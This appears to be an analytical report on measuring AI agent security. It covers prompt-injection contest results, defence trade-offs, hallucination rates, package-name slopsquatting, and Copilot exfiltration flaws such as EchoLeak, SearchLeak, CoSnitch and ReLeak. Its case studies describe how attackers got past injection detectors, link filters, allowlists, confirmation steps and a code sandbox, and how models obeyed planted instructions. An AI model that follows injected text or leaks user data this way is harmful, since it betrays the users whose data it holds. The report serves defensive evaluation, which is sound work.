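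Because of this condition, the published rates are lower than the rates at which agents took the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took it in about 16% of attempts, and its reply also met the condition in about 53% of those cases, which gives the published 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the reply met the condition in about 24% of such cases, so its published 0.5% corresponds to a harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. A company whose agent can make payments should care about the rate of harmful actions, since an overpayment costs the same whether or not the agent's reply mentions it.

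#### A steady rate of new breaks

Participants kept finding successful attacks until the contest ended, and for every model the number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. If each model had only a few weak points, successes should have levelled off once participants had used those up.

However, the curves do not show that participants kept finding new weaknesses. The organisers removed only exact duplicates, so a participant could change a few words in a text that worked and score again. In one case, a single participant wrote 63 nearly identical texts that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Some curves also became steeper between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because someone had found an effective approach and reused it. A mixture of new discoveries and reuse would explain the steady rate. The distinction matters less to a defender than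 it might seem, because a text that works in 21 scenarios is more dangerous than 21 texts that each work in one.

#### Transfer between models

Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two more to see whether an attack that works on one model also works on others. The results depended heavily on which model an attack had originally beaten. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

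An attacker who does not know which model a company uses therefore does best to practise on the strongest one available. The same result gives testers reason to be wary of public attack collections. To limit misuse, the organisers published only 95 of the successful attacks, all against Qwen, and chose ones that had not worked on any of the closed commercial models. A company that tried those 95 on one of the same commercial models would therefore probably see every attack fail. The organisers offer tests on the full collection on request.

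#### What the rates mean

Dziemian and colleagues caution that their attackers knew more than real ones would. Participants could read the whole conversation, knew exactly which tool call they needed and could see which tools the agent had already used. The researchers therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, and warn against reading them as measures of security in real use.

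"Upper bound" is apt as far as the attackers' knowledge goes, but some other features of the contest lower the success rates. The rates average experts' attempts with beginners' and exclude harmful actions that the agent disclosed. Participants also could not follow up over several turns, as someone in a long email exchange could. The organisers turned off extended reasoning in most of the models, which may have raised the rates instead. In Kimi K2, the only model they reran both ways, reasoning reduced the success rate of the collected attacks from 35% to 30%.

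The rates also depend on which participants attacked which model. In the smaller contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, participants succeeded in 9.3% of attempts on one undefended model and in 23.8% when the PromptGuard detector protected it. A detector only blocks text, so it can hardly have made the model easier to attack. The people who attacked the protected version were probably more skilled, or had already found an attack that worked. Differences of a few percentage points between models in a public contest should therefore not decide a purchase. The gap between 0.5% and 8.5% is more convincing, because most models faced a similar number of attackers and the ranking stayed largely stable throughout.

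Even the lowest rate, 0.5%, means a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts.

### Newer models and stronger attackers

Developers have since replaced the models in the contest, and the newer ones resist its attacks much better. Of the collected attacks, 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro, which the organisers added for the reruns, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. By autumn 2026, according to Kurakin and colleagues, the success rate was below 1% for recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

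Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind then tested whether this meant the problem was solved. They built 100 new scenarios, and a team of 16 AI agents made up to 320 attempts to attack each one. An attack succeeded only if the target made a particular tool call that was unrelated to the user's request and correct in nearly every detail. Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant of the seven models tested, resisted every attack in 87 scenarios over the first 150 attempts, but in only 66 over the full 320. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in ten, and three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, in one each.

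The results depended heavily on which model did the attacking. Gemini 4 Argon held out for 150 attempts in all 100 scenarios against older Gemini Flash models, but in only 87 when the attacker was Gemini 4 Argon itself. A vendor that tested with the older attackers could have published a perfect score that went out of date when a better model was released, even if the vendor kept exactly the same model, prompt and code.

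Three features of the study limit how far its results apply to a real product. The target actions were random and mostly harmless, whereas a model might refuse a money transfer that it recognised as suspicious. Google's additional defences outside the model were switched off. The attackers could also see how the target responded to each attempt. In a separate trial on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, Kurakin and colleagues left Google's outside defences on and used a weaker attacker against Gemini 3.6 Flash. The attacker succeeded in six of the 80 scenarios within 25 attempts per scenario.

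*AutoPI* (2026) found something similar for a smaller current model, Claude Haiku 5.5. None of the paper's four adaptive attackers succeeded against it in more than 6.2% of the AgentDojo scenarios. The paper compares this with the rates of 95% or more that Nasr and colleagues reached against several defences a year earlier, but notes that the attackers and budgets differed. Such a gap is still hard to explain without real progress in the models. The progress seems very uneven, which matters to a company choosing a model, because the three open models that failed in 99 of 100 scenarios score well on ordinary tests of ability.

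### What defences cost in ordinary work

Some of the 12 defences reduce how many user tasks an agent completes, as the last column of the results shows. Without a defence, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of AgentDojo's user tasks. With either Protect AI or PIGuard in front of it, it completed 39%. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching barely reduced task completion with this model, but with Llama 3.3 70B, Spotlighting cut it from 57% to 39%.

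A completion rate can miss subtler damage. If an assistant silently skips a supplier's request to disregard an earlier invoice, it passes every injection test, but the clerk never learns that the supplier withdrew the invoice.

*Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that can detect this kind of loss. In one example, the user asks for a list of all the universities in a document, which contains a planted question mentioning one more university. A model that obeys the planted text answers the question. A model that treats the question as part of the document adds the university to the list, and a model that discards the question leaves the university out. An ordinary injection test would count including the university and leaving it out as equally good.

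They ran 1,168 such examples on 48 combinations of model, defence and reasoning setting. "Security" is the share of cases in which the model did not obey the planted text, and "fidelity" is the share in which it did not discard that text. No combination scored high on both. Llama 3.3 70B with no defence had 96.5% fidelity and 47.8% security. After SecAlign training, which teaches a model to prefer the user's instruction to a planted one, its security rose to 99.3% and its fidelity fell to 71.0%. ASIDE, the design that rotates the embeddings of data, had a similar effect on a smaller Llama model. It cut the share of planted instructions the model obeyed from 49% to 6% but raised the share it discarded from 8% to 25%.

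In a separate set of tests with tool calls, three commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4) all reached 100% security, but their fidelity was between 53% and 73%. The security score alone did not reflect their imperfect fidelity or the differences between them.

This drawback is at least partly avoidable. Hermon and colleagues trained a SecAlign model further, rewarding it most for treating planted text as data, less for discarding the text and least for obeying it. On document editing, which the extra training did not include, the model kept the planted text as data in 81% of cases, up from 43%, and still obeyed it less than 1% of the time. However, the attacks were all fixed in advance, so nobody knows whether the model would resist an attacker who adapts to it.

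How much text a company should be willing to lose depends on what each mistake costs. Let α be the probability that a suspicious passage is an attack, C_sec the cost of obeying an attack and C_fid the cost of discarding honest text. Discarding the passage is cheaper on average when α × C_sec is greater than (1 − α) × C_fid, which means when

α > C_fid / (C_fid + C_sec).

If obeying an attack costs the furniture maker a €3,600 overpayment, and discarding an honest passage costs €40 of a clerk's time, the assistant should discard any passage with more than about a 1.1% chance (40/3,640) of being an attack. If the company also uses the model to translate contracts, discarding an honest clause might cost €1,000 and obeying an attack that spoils the translation €50. The threshold then rises to about 95%, so the same detector setting cannot suit both jobs. Holding a doubtful invoice for a person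 to read partly avoids this trade-off, because the text is not lost.

Some defences look safe only because they discard nearly all the content they are given. *MINE* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, tested several methods on questions about documents that contained injections. MELON and INDIRECT-PIA had low attack success rates, but they answered only 9.8% and 6.2% of the questions correctly because they had discarded the document. The paper's own method answered 85% correctly, and attacks succeeded about 5% of the time. On longer documents, it answered 65% correctly and attacks succeeded 23% of the time.

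The effect of a defence on task completion also varies from model to model. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested defences on selected tasks where fixed attacks had worked especially well. Adding explicit instructions against injection to the prompt reduced the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%. Task completion under attack rose by 42 percentage points for one Gemini model, probably because the attacks no longer diverted it from its work, but fell by 17 points for one of Google's open Gemma models. A company therefore cannot rely on someone else's report to predict this effect unless it uses the same model.

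### From a benchmark to one company's service

The program around a model can change whether an attack succeeds. Nguyen and colleagues ran most of their tests in a simple research program that lets the model type commands into a computer. When they repeated attacks that had worked there in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, with the same model and task, only 102 of 456 (22.4%) still worked. The models that had been easiest to attack in the research program were not always the easiest to attack in the commercial agents.

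Part of that drop may come from ordinary variation between runs, since Dziemian and colleagues also found that many successful attacks failed when repeated on the same model. More importantly, the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues does not show that the commercial agents are safer overall, because they repeated only attacks that had already worked in the research program and so could not find any that work only in the commercial agents. The experiment does show that a success rate from one program is a poor estimate for another.

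Low rates can also have causes unrelated to security. In the same study, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 3.2% of the time, the lowest rate of the 19 models, but a spending limit had cut many of its runs short, and Nguyen and colleagues advise against reading the figure as robustness. An attacker may also be better suited to some models than to others. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, tried to inject a new model in 85 recorded agent sessions. The report urges caution in comparing the result with other models' results, partly because Shade had trained against Claude models. A buyer comparing two vendors' injection scores should therefore ask who attacked each model, how many attempts were made, and what the attacker had trained against.

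Published experiments are most useful to a company when the attack succeeds. If attackers got past a detector that the furniture maker is about to buy, the company knows that the detector can be bypassed and should plan for that. A failure to break a defence is much weaker evidence. Nasr and colleagues write that an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

The company can reliably measure some things itself. For example, it can run last year's honest invoices through a detector and count how many it blocks. The count is a fair guide to next year as long as the suppliers and formats stay similar. Liu recommends this kind of test, on the agent's own material, over any published score.

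To learn about attacks, the company would have to hire people to attack its complete service, including its own prompt, tools and payment form. They could find weaknesses that no public benchmark contains, such as a supplier field that nobody had realised could contain text written by outsiders. As with any penetration test, if they found nothing, that would show only that this team found no weaknesses in the time it had.

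## Experiments: how often outputs are false, and how attackers can use that

Published hallucination rates for the same model can differ by a factor of 25, depending on which questions the tester asks and how the tester counts false replies. The rates vary this much even though hallucination should be easier to measure than injection, because a tester can use questions with known answers and doesn't have to simulate an attack.

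### Guessing rates of current models

*AA-Omniscience v1.1* consists of hard factual questions about business, law, health, software and other subjects. Artificial Analysis, the company that produces it, compares AI models and publishes a "hallucination rate" for each one, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully correct, including partly correct answers and admissions of not knowing. This rate measures guessing, meaning how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have declined to answer.

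In October and November 2026, leading models guessed on between 4% and 59% of the questions they could not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis reported the 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

A guessing rate of 59% means that, of the questions a model did not answer correctly, it answered 59% wrongly and declined the rest. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 10, its guessing rate is 50%, but only 10% of its responses are false. The table shows both figures for four models. Some entries are calculated from the benchmark's net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

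| Model | Guessing rate | Right answers, share of all questions | Wrong answers, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65% | 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57% | 79% | 12% |

Claude Opus 5.5 has a lower guessing rate than Claude Fable 5.2, but it gives more wrong answers because it knows less. A buyer therefore can't tell from guessing rate alone which model will give fewer wrong answers.

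Per 100 questions, Fable gives 31 more right answers than Argon and about 10 more wrong ones, so Argon is the better choice if a wrong answer costs more than about three times what a right one is worth. In the earlier example of automatic invoice verdicts, a wrong answer cost 90 times what a right one was worth. At that ratio, even Argon's 2% error rate would cost more than its right answers earned on questions as hard as these.

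An update or a setting can change the guessing rate sharply. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra in September, then rose to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. Gemini 4 Carbon guesses on 11% of the questions it does not answer correctly at high reasoning effort, and on 4% at medium effort. A low rate does not show that a model can answer many questions correctly, since LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates (8%).

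The questions are deliberately difficult. When the benchmark came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models were right only slightly more often than wrong. Fable now gets 79 right for every 12 wrong, although Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy. Models should do better on everyday questions.

OpenAI's own hallucination figure for GPT-6 Astra came from a different test and was far below 51%. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the launch announcement and found a rate of 4.2% in the early ones and 2% in a copy saved about two hours later. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol also fell, from 12.2% to 9.4%, and OpenAI kept changing the metric afterwards. The company said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the available model's performance. That is reasonable, but it means that even the developer,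 with full access to the model, needed several attempts to settle on a number.

### Answers from documents and legal research

The invoice assistant mostly has to be accurate about text in its prompt, which is a different skill from recalling facts. The software company Vectara measures how often a model's summary of a document contains claims the document does not support. CodingFleet's company blog, which reports these results second-hand, gives rates of 5.5% for GPT-5.4 Mini, 9.3% for GPT-5.5 and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. In the same comparison, Claude Opus 4.7 had the second-best net score on AA-Omniscience. If those figures are right, a company that chose a model for its factual knowledge could end up with one that is less faithful to the company's own documents.

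GDP.pdf, a benchmark by the data company Surge AI, comes closer to office work. It uses 100 professional documents with 4,592 pages in total, and the model has to combine evidence from text, tables, charts, footnotes and exclusions (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Experts wrote 1,275 criteria for the answers, and a model passes a task only if its answer meets all the criteria for that task. In September 2026 the best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 33.2% of the tasks. Artificial Analysis reports in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) that Gemini 4 Neon passed 33.4% in November, but only 28.0% at a higher effort setting.

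An answer also fails if it leaves something out, so the share of answers that contain a falsehood may be lower than two-thirds. Each document has about 13 criteria, and a model that met each one 92% of the time, independently, would pass only about a third of tasks with 13 criteria (0.92¹³ ≈ 0.34). Still, an all-or-nothing score suits the furniture maker's problem quite well, because a note that gets the quantity, the supplier and the tax clause right but takes the price from the wrong row still leads to an overpayment.

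In legal research, a citation can be genuine while the claim attached to it is false. In *Position*, Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) therefore argue that a test of legal answers should check five things about each cited authority: that it exists, applies in the relevant jurisdiction, is current, has the legal status the answer gives it, and supports the claim. They cite research from 2025 in which commercial legal tools with retrieval gave fewer wrong or wrongly sourced answers, but still gave some. The invoice note with the invented tax rise would pass a test that checked only whether the citation was real.

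Artificial Analysis also runs a version of a legal benchmark by Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms. It has 120 private tasks in 24 areas of practice, and three judges grade each piece of work against a list of criteria. According to Artificial Analysis, the current version gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every criterion. Without this rule, a memo could meet them all and lose nothing for a false sentence. A company's test suite has the same gap if it checks only whether the expected content is present.

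### Invented software packages

The clearest example of a false output creating a security hole comes from programming. Programmers use packages, ready-made pieces of code that they install by name from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). Language models that write code also suggest packages, some of which do not exist.

Suppose the furniture maker's developer asks a coding assistant for a program that reads invoices in an unusual format, and the answer includes a command to install a package with an invented name. If nobody has registered that name, the installation fails and the developer loses a few minutes. But anyone with an email address can register an unused name, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads. An outsider can find out which names models tend to invent and publish malicious code under one of them. If the assistant suggests that name,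 the installation succeeds and the outsider's code runs on the developer's computer, which may have access to the payment system.

Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting. The attacker never sends any text to the model the developer is using, so even a perfect defence against prompt injection would not stop it.

Spracklen and colleagues made the first large measurement, using 576,000 code samples from 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages suggested by commercial models and 21.7% of those suggested by open models did not exist. In *Importing Phantoms* (2025), Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues tested 11 models of the same period in three programming languages. Depending on the model and the language, between 0.22% and 46.15% of requests produced at least one invented package. These are percentages of requests, while the first study's are percentages of packages,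 so the two sets of results are not comparable.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the study by Spracklen and colleagues with the same programming questions and five newer models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V3.2. In the corrected version of November 2026, which covers 199,840 responses, the models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned. GPT-4 Turbo, the best commercial model in the earlier study, also invented 3.6%. DeepSeek, the only open model in the new group, has closed the gap with the commercial models, but the best result did not improve in about two years.

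Which model looks safest depends on whether one counts invented packages or the responses that contain them. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest share of invented packages (5.0%) but the lowest share of responses containing one (2.2%), largely because it returned no usable code for almost a third of the questions. All five models invented more packages for Python than for JavaScript, and more for questions written by a language model than for questions programmers had posted online.

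These rates are for models working from memory. Churilov did not test agents that look up packages before suggesting them, and such agents might avoid the problem. All five models are also older than the leading models of late 2026.

### Why even these falsehoods are hard to count

The first three versions of Churilov's paper reported that models named nonexistent packages at rates of 4.6% to 6.1%, and the November correction lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. The rates needed correcting even though a package's existence should be about the easiest thing to check in a model's output, since a public registry holds the answer.

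For Claude Haiku 4.5, the correction removed 296 of 1,394 supposed inventions. Of these, 189 came from correct code that the earlier versions had counted as hallucinated. In Python, a program can refer to a package by a different name from the one in the registry. For example, programs refer to the package PyYAML as "yaml". Another 51 packages had existed when the model named them but were missing from the 2025 lists that the earlier versions used. A further 44 were names that no registry would accept, so an attacker could not have registered them.

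For the November version, Churilov looked up each remaining name in the live registries by two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and compared the date of each package with the date of the response. Some errors probably remain in both directions, because the list that matches program names with package names covers only about 1,157 common ones, and the search for installation commands missed several common forms.

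The identity of one model is in doubt, because requests using the supplier's general name for DeepSeek V3.2 returned a label for a different version during the same period.

Even a count of names in a public registry can need a correction of that size, so a company should be cautious about any single hallucination rate for free text, where a person or another model has to decide whether each claim is true. The original count overstated how often the models invented names because it treated every name missing from an outdated list as an invention, while a judge that accepts any plausible claim would understate how often models hallucinate.

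### Names that several models invent

Churilov found 2,282 different invented package names across the five models. The same 104 names came up in all five models. They make up less than 5% of the invented names but about 42% of all mentions of invented packages (2,699 of 6,363).

The models may invent the same names because they learned from the same tutorials, which refer to a package by an informal name, or because they all extend the same naming habits too far. In either case, their errors are not independent. If the furniture maker's developer checked the first model's suggestion by asking a second company's model for the same code, the second model might well invent the same name. This is the problem of correlated judges again, and here it also helps the attacker, who can reach users of several models by registering one name.

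Not all 104 names are available to an attacker. Four are in a part of npm reserved for one organisation. PyPI's security team reviewed an earlier, longer list and reported that PyPI's rules left 41 of the Python names on it open to registration. More than half of the 104 differ by one character from the name of a real package. Attackers would want these even if language models did not exist, because people also make typing mistakes.

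### Whether anyone registers the names

In April 2026, Churilov privately disclosed the list of shared names to PyPI and the security company Socket. The next day, Churilov accidentally published the list in a public code repository, where it stayed for six months. Before checking which names had been registered, Churilov wrote down a plan to use the accident to test whether publication attracts attackers. If it does, attackers should have registered the published names more often than the unpublished ones.

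The data give no sign that they had. By November, someone had registered one of the 104 published names (1.0%) and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones (1.1%). In the main comparison, which used only names of similar length and frequency, the counts were 0 of 87 published names and 2 of 101 unpublished names that four of the five models had invented.

These numbers are too small to show that publishing such lists is safe. By the 3/n rule, 0 registrations out of 87 is compatible with a registration rate of about 3.4%, three times the overall rate. The publication was also obscure: the archived copy had only 20 known downloads. A list on a popular security blog could have a very different effect.

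A registration is not necessarily an attack. One of the 25 packages had contained malware, which npm removed. Another was an empty placeholder that its owner described as a reservation, and the one registered from the published list was also empty. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22. Defenders sometimes register such names too. Krishna and colleagues found one registered by a security engineer, with a notice telling anyone who installed it to check what ChatGPT had written for them.

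At least 23 of the package names that the models suggested had been used for malware, which the registries had removed before the study. Attackers have therefore chosen some of the same names that models produce, though they may not have got the idea from a model. They may have been hoping that developers would mistype the name of a real package. The attackers' reason makes little difference to the developer. The models still suggested the names after the registries removed the malware, presumably because removing a package does not change a model that has already learned its name.

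### Likely harm

For a single company, the average risk from invented packages looks small. About 2.7% of the responses in the 2026 study contained an invented name, and someone registered about 1.1% of those names within six months. If the registered names were no more common than the rest, roughly one response in 3,400 would have suggested a package that someone later registered. For the one registration known to have contained malware, the figure is about one in 86,000. The developer would also have to install the package before the registry removed it, and the study did not measure how often that happens.

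An attacker can choose names that recur, however. On average, each of the 104 shared names appeared 26 times in the 199,840 responses. At that rate, the models would suggest a given shared name about 130 times in a million similar requests. The true rate per request is probably lower, because much everyday programming needs no new package. But registration is free, all the model responses for the study cost only about $1,160, and an attacker needs only a few successful installations to make the effort worthwhile.

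The low registration rate is therefore better evidence of what attackers did in those six months than of what they could do. A developer can guard against invented package names by checking that a package exists before installing it, but that check passes once an attacker has registered the name.

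## Deployed systems: injection flaws found in commercial assistants

Security researchers have also compromised assistants that companies were already using. Several teams have attacked Microsoft's Copilot products since early 2025, for example, and kept finding new ways to attack them after Microsoft patched the old ones.

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant for businesses that works inside Outlook, Teams and the Office programs. When an employee asks a question, it searches the mail, calendar and files the employee is allowed to open and adds what it finds to the prompt. Copilot Personal is a separate product for consumers. An attacker who takes control of either can access whatever the user can.

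Most of these flaws let an attacker copy data, not trigger a payment. Suppose the furniture maker's clerk uses Microsoft 365 Copilot, a rival supplier has emailed a quote of €11 a crate, and the current supplier's bookkeeper wants to see it. The attack has to make Copilot find the email and send its contents outside the company. The original email stays in the mailbox, so nobody has a reason to investigate, whereas an overpayment eventually shows up in the accounts.

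### EchoLeak

In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, found EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstructed the case in *EchoLeak*. The attacker only had to email an employee of the target company. If the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question and its search retrieved that email, the model followed instructions hidden in it. Copilot's answer then carried confidential text from the employee's mail or files to the attacker's server. Researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim doesn't have to open the message or follow a link.

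Three safeguards failed. A detector for injected text missed the message, which read like normal business correspondence. A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers missed links written in one format. The browser loaded content only from approved addresses, but a Microsoft service on the approved list passed the data on.

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* likewise reported Microsoft's statement that no bad actors had accessed user data.

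Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system. On the day of the disclosure, Willison's *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'* (2025) described it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. It differed from them in needing no click. Researchers carried out the "theft" as a demonstration, which is evidence that the attack worked but not that criminals used it.

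Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of private data, text from attackers and a way to send data out. An assistant that answers questions from a mailbox needs the private data, and anyone can send the mailbox an email. Microsoft can therefore try to recognise hostile text or block the ways to send data out.

### SearchLeak and CoSnitch

In June 2026 Varonis, a company that sells data security software, published SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), a flaw in the search function of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise. The attack required an employee to click once on a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The link contained the attacker's request, which Copilot ran as if the employee had typed it. According to *SearchLeak* (2026), the attack exposed emails, login codes for other services, meeting details and company files. A step meant to make Copilot's output harmless acted too late, and the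 data left through Microsoft's search engine Bing, which was on the list of approved sites.

Microsoft fixed SearchLeak on its servers too, and ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* noted no reports of active exploitation. Sources disagreed about the flaw's severity. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reported that Microsoft labelled it critical but scored it 6.5 out of 10 (medium), while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* attributed the difference to Microsoft counting the required click as a mitigating factor, which the database did not. TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* gave Microsoft's rating as 10 out of 10.

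CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301), which Varonis published that August, affected Copilot Personal. After the user clicked one link, Copilot ran the attacker's request without the confirmation it normally needed. The attacker could then read earlier chats and anything the user had connected, such as Gmail, Google Drive, OneDrive and a calendar. The data left through Copilot's ordinary ability to open web pages.

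Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a separate flaw in how Copilot summarised web pages. A hostile page could save instructions in Copilot's long-term memory, where they stayed until the user deleted them, even after a password change. In one test, the researchers used this to make Copilot tell the user that a known security flaw posed no risk. A user who noticed the error would probably have taken it for a hallucination.

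Varonis found the flaw by repeatedly asking Copilot why it could not run a request without confirmation. Copilot gave technical explanations for its refusals, one of which mentioned an undocumented feature that turned out to work. Microsoft's fix required no action from users, but how it works is not public. In *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, TechRadar speculated that Microsoft had told Copilot to stop explaining its safeguards. If that were the whole fix, it would not stop people who already knew about the feature. Outsiders can check that the published attack no longer works, but they cannot easily find out why.

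Varonis saw no evidence that anyone had exploited CoSnitch. It wrote of data leaving "enterprises", but the United Nations University (UNU) stresses that the flaw was in the consumer product. A business was exposed only if its employees had connected work accounts to Copilot Personal, which is quite plausible but a different risk from a flaw in software the business bought.

Both attacks resemble Reprompt, an earlier one-click flaw in Copilot Personal that Taler (2026) described for Varonis. The researchers were surprised that the same entry point worked in the business product, which was supposed to have stronger protection. Microsoft had known about CoSnitch for about six months when SearchLeak became public, and it fixed the business product roughly two months before the consumer one.

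### ReLeak

On 3 December 2026, Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, announced three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. They came from the team that had found EchoLeak, which now works as Cato AI Labs because the network security company Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025. As with EchoLeak, each attack began with an email that nobody had to open, and it could reach any data the employee could. The three flaws differ in how the data got out:

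- **Images (CVE-2026-124115).** Copilot's answer included an image, and Bing passed the data on when the browser loaded it. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, notes that SearchLeak had used a similar channel but had needed a click.
- **Generated files (CVE-2026-124132).** Copilot can create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. Microsoft's background processing of these files sent the data out one to eight minutes after the chat had ended, even if the employee never opened the file.
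- **Code (CVE-2026-78501).** Copilot can write and run small programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that Microsoft's documentation says has no network traffic in or out. The researchers broke the isolation and sent data directly to an outside server.

*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft's injection defences blocked none of the three. Microsoft has since fixed all of them on its servers, and Cato knows of no affected customers. Companies can also give the code tool to agents they build with Microsoft's products, but Antipov reports no confirmation that the flaw affected those agents.

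The sandbox failed even though it is a deterministic safeguard, which shows that documentation is no substitute for testing. But engineers know how to investigate whether a sandbox lets traffic out, and Microsoft fixed this flaw fastest.

| Flaw | Reported to Microsoft | Fixed | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 | About 4 months |
| CoSnitch | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | About 8 months |
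| ReLeak, code | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 4 to 7 weeks |
| ReLeak, generated files | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 11 November 2026 | 12 to 15 weeks |
| ReLeak, images | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 15 November 2026 | 12 to 16 weeks |

These are minimum periods of exposure, since each flaw existed for some time before anyone reported it. During that time, customers did not know about the flaw, so they could not have protected themselves against it specifically. They could only have limited what Copilot could read.

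### Safeguards that pass their own tests

Each safeguard that EchoLeak bypassed could have passed a reasonable test beforehand. Testers could have found that the detector caught nearly all of a large collection of known injections and that the filter removed links in the usual format. The rule about approved addresses held even during the attack, because the browser contacted only a Microsoft service. That service also worked as its developers intended, fetching content from an address it received.

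The system failed to meet the requirement that confidential text must not reach an outsider by any route. No single component can meet this requirement, so testing the components one by one does not establish that the system meets it. In SearchLeak, even a correct test of the right component could have misled people. A tester who examined Copilot's finished answers would have found them harmless, because the clean-up step did run, but only after the data had left.

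Varonis writes that each of SearchLeak's weaknesses "might seem manageable" alone. A developer who found one in a routine review could reasonably have given it low priority, since the other safeguards would normally stop an attack.

People often justify layered protection by multiplying the safeguards' failure rates, which is correct for attacks picked at random but not for an attacker who can work on one safeguard at a time. If three safeguards each stop 90% of attacks independently, only one random attack in 1,000 gets past all of them. But an attacker who has a practice account, can see which safeguard stopped each attempt, and keeps whatever got past the previous one needs about ten attempts for each safeguard, or 30 in all, instead of 1,000. The timeline that Reddy and Gujral give for EchoLeak looks like this kind of work. Aim Labs got past the detector and the link filter, then examined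 the list of approved addresses and explored one Microsoft service before settling on another.

Testing the complete product is better. A tester can plant a hostile email, ask Copilot a question and watch for data leaving. But if an assistant reads four kinds of outside material and has five ways to send data, there are 20 pairs to test, each with endless possible wordings. Adding one more way to send data adds four more pairs. The tester also has to know where to look and for how long, because a test that stopped when the chat ended would have missed the flaw in generated files.

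### What the patches achieved

SearchLeak depended on every one of its weaknesses, so Microsoft could have stopped it by fixing any one of them. That would have left the others available for a different attack, which may be why ReLeak, reported by Cato only weeks after the SearchLeak fix, used a similar channel through Bing. Alternatively, Microsoft may have closed the old channel and the researchers may have found a variant.

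Microsoft can add the EchoLeak email to its regression tests, and Copilot will presumably pass from then on. Even an accurate pass would not have helped against ReLeak, which used other routes. Some of those routes came with new features. Faisal points out that as Copilot gained the ability to show images, write files and run code, each ability became a new way for data to leave. A company that approved Copilot after the EchoLeak fix therefore approved a product that kept changing.

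In every attack these patches address, Copilot treats text supplied by an outsider as an instruction. That recurrence makes the patches more worrying than the frequent security patches for browsers and operating systems, which people reasonably keep using. A long series of patches does not by itself show that a problem has no general solution, but this one still has no general fix like the one for SQL injection. A year after EchoLeak, Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made."

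That seems fair about the underlying weakness but harsh about the patches. None of these reports describes a complete attack working again on the same product after Microsoft fixed it. Because the fixes were on Microsoft's servers, they also reached every customer at once, whereas customers can take months to install patches for ordinary software. An attacker who had bought or copied the EchoLeak method would have been left without a working attack in May 2025, while one able to do original research would have lost some time.

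It is hard to say how much time. Cato's researchers used AI agents to write test cases, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt, which probably makes the next route easier to find. Microsoft can use the same methods to search first, but it has to find every route that matters, because an attacker could use any it misses.

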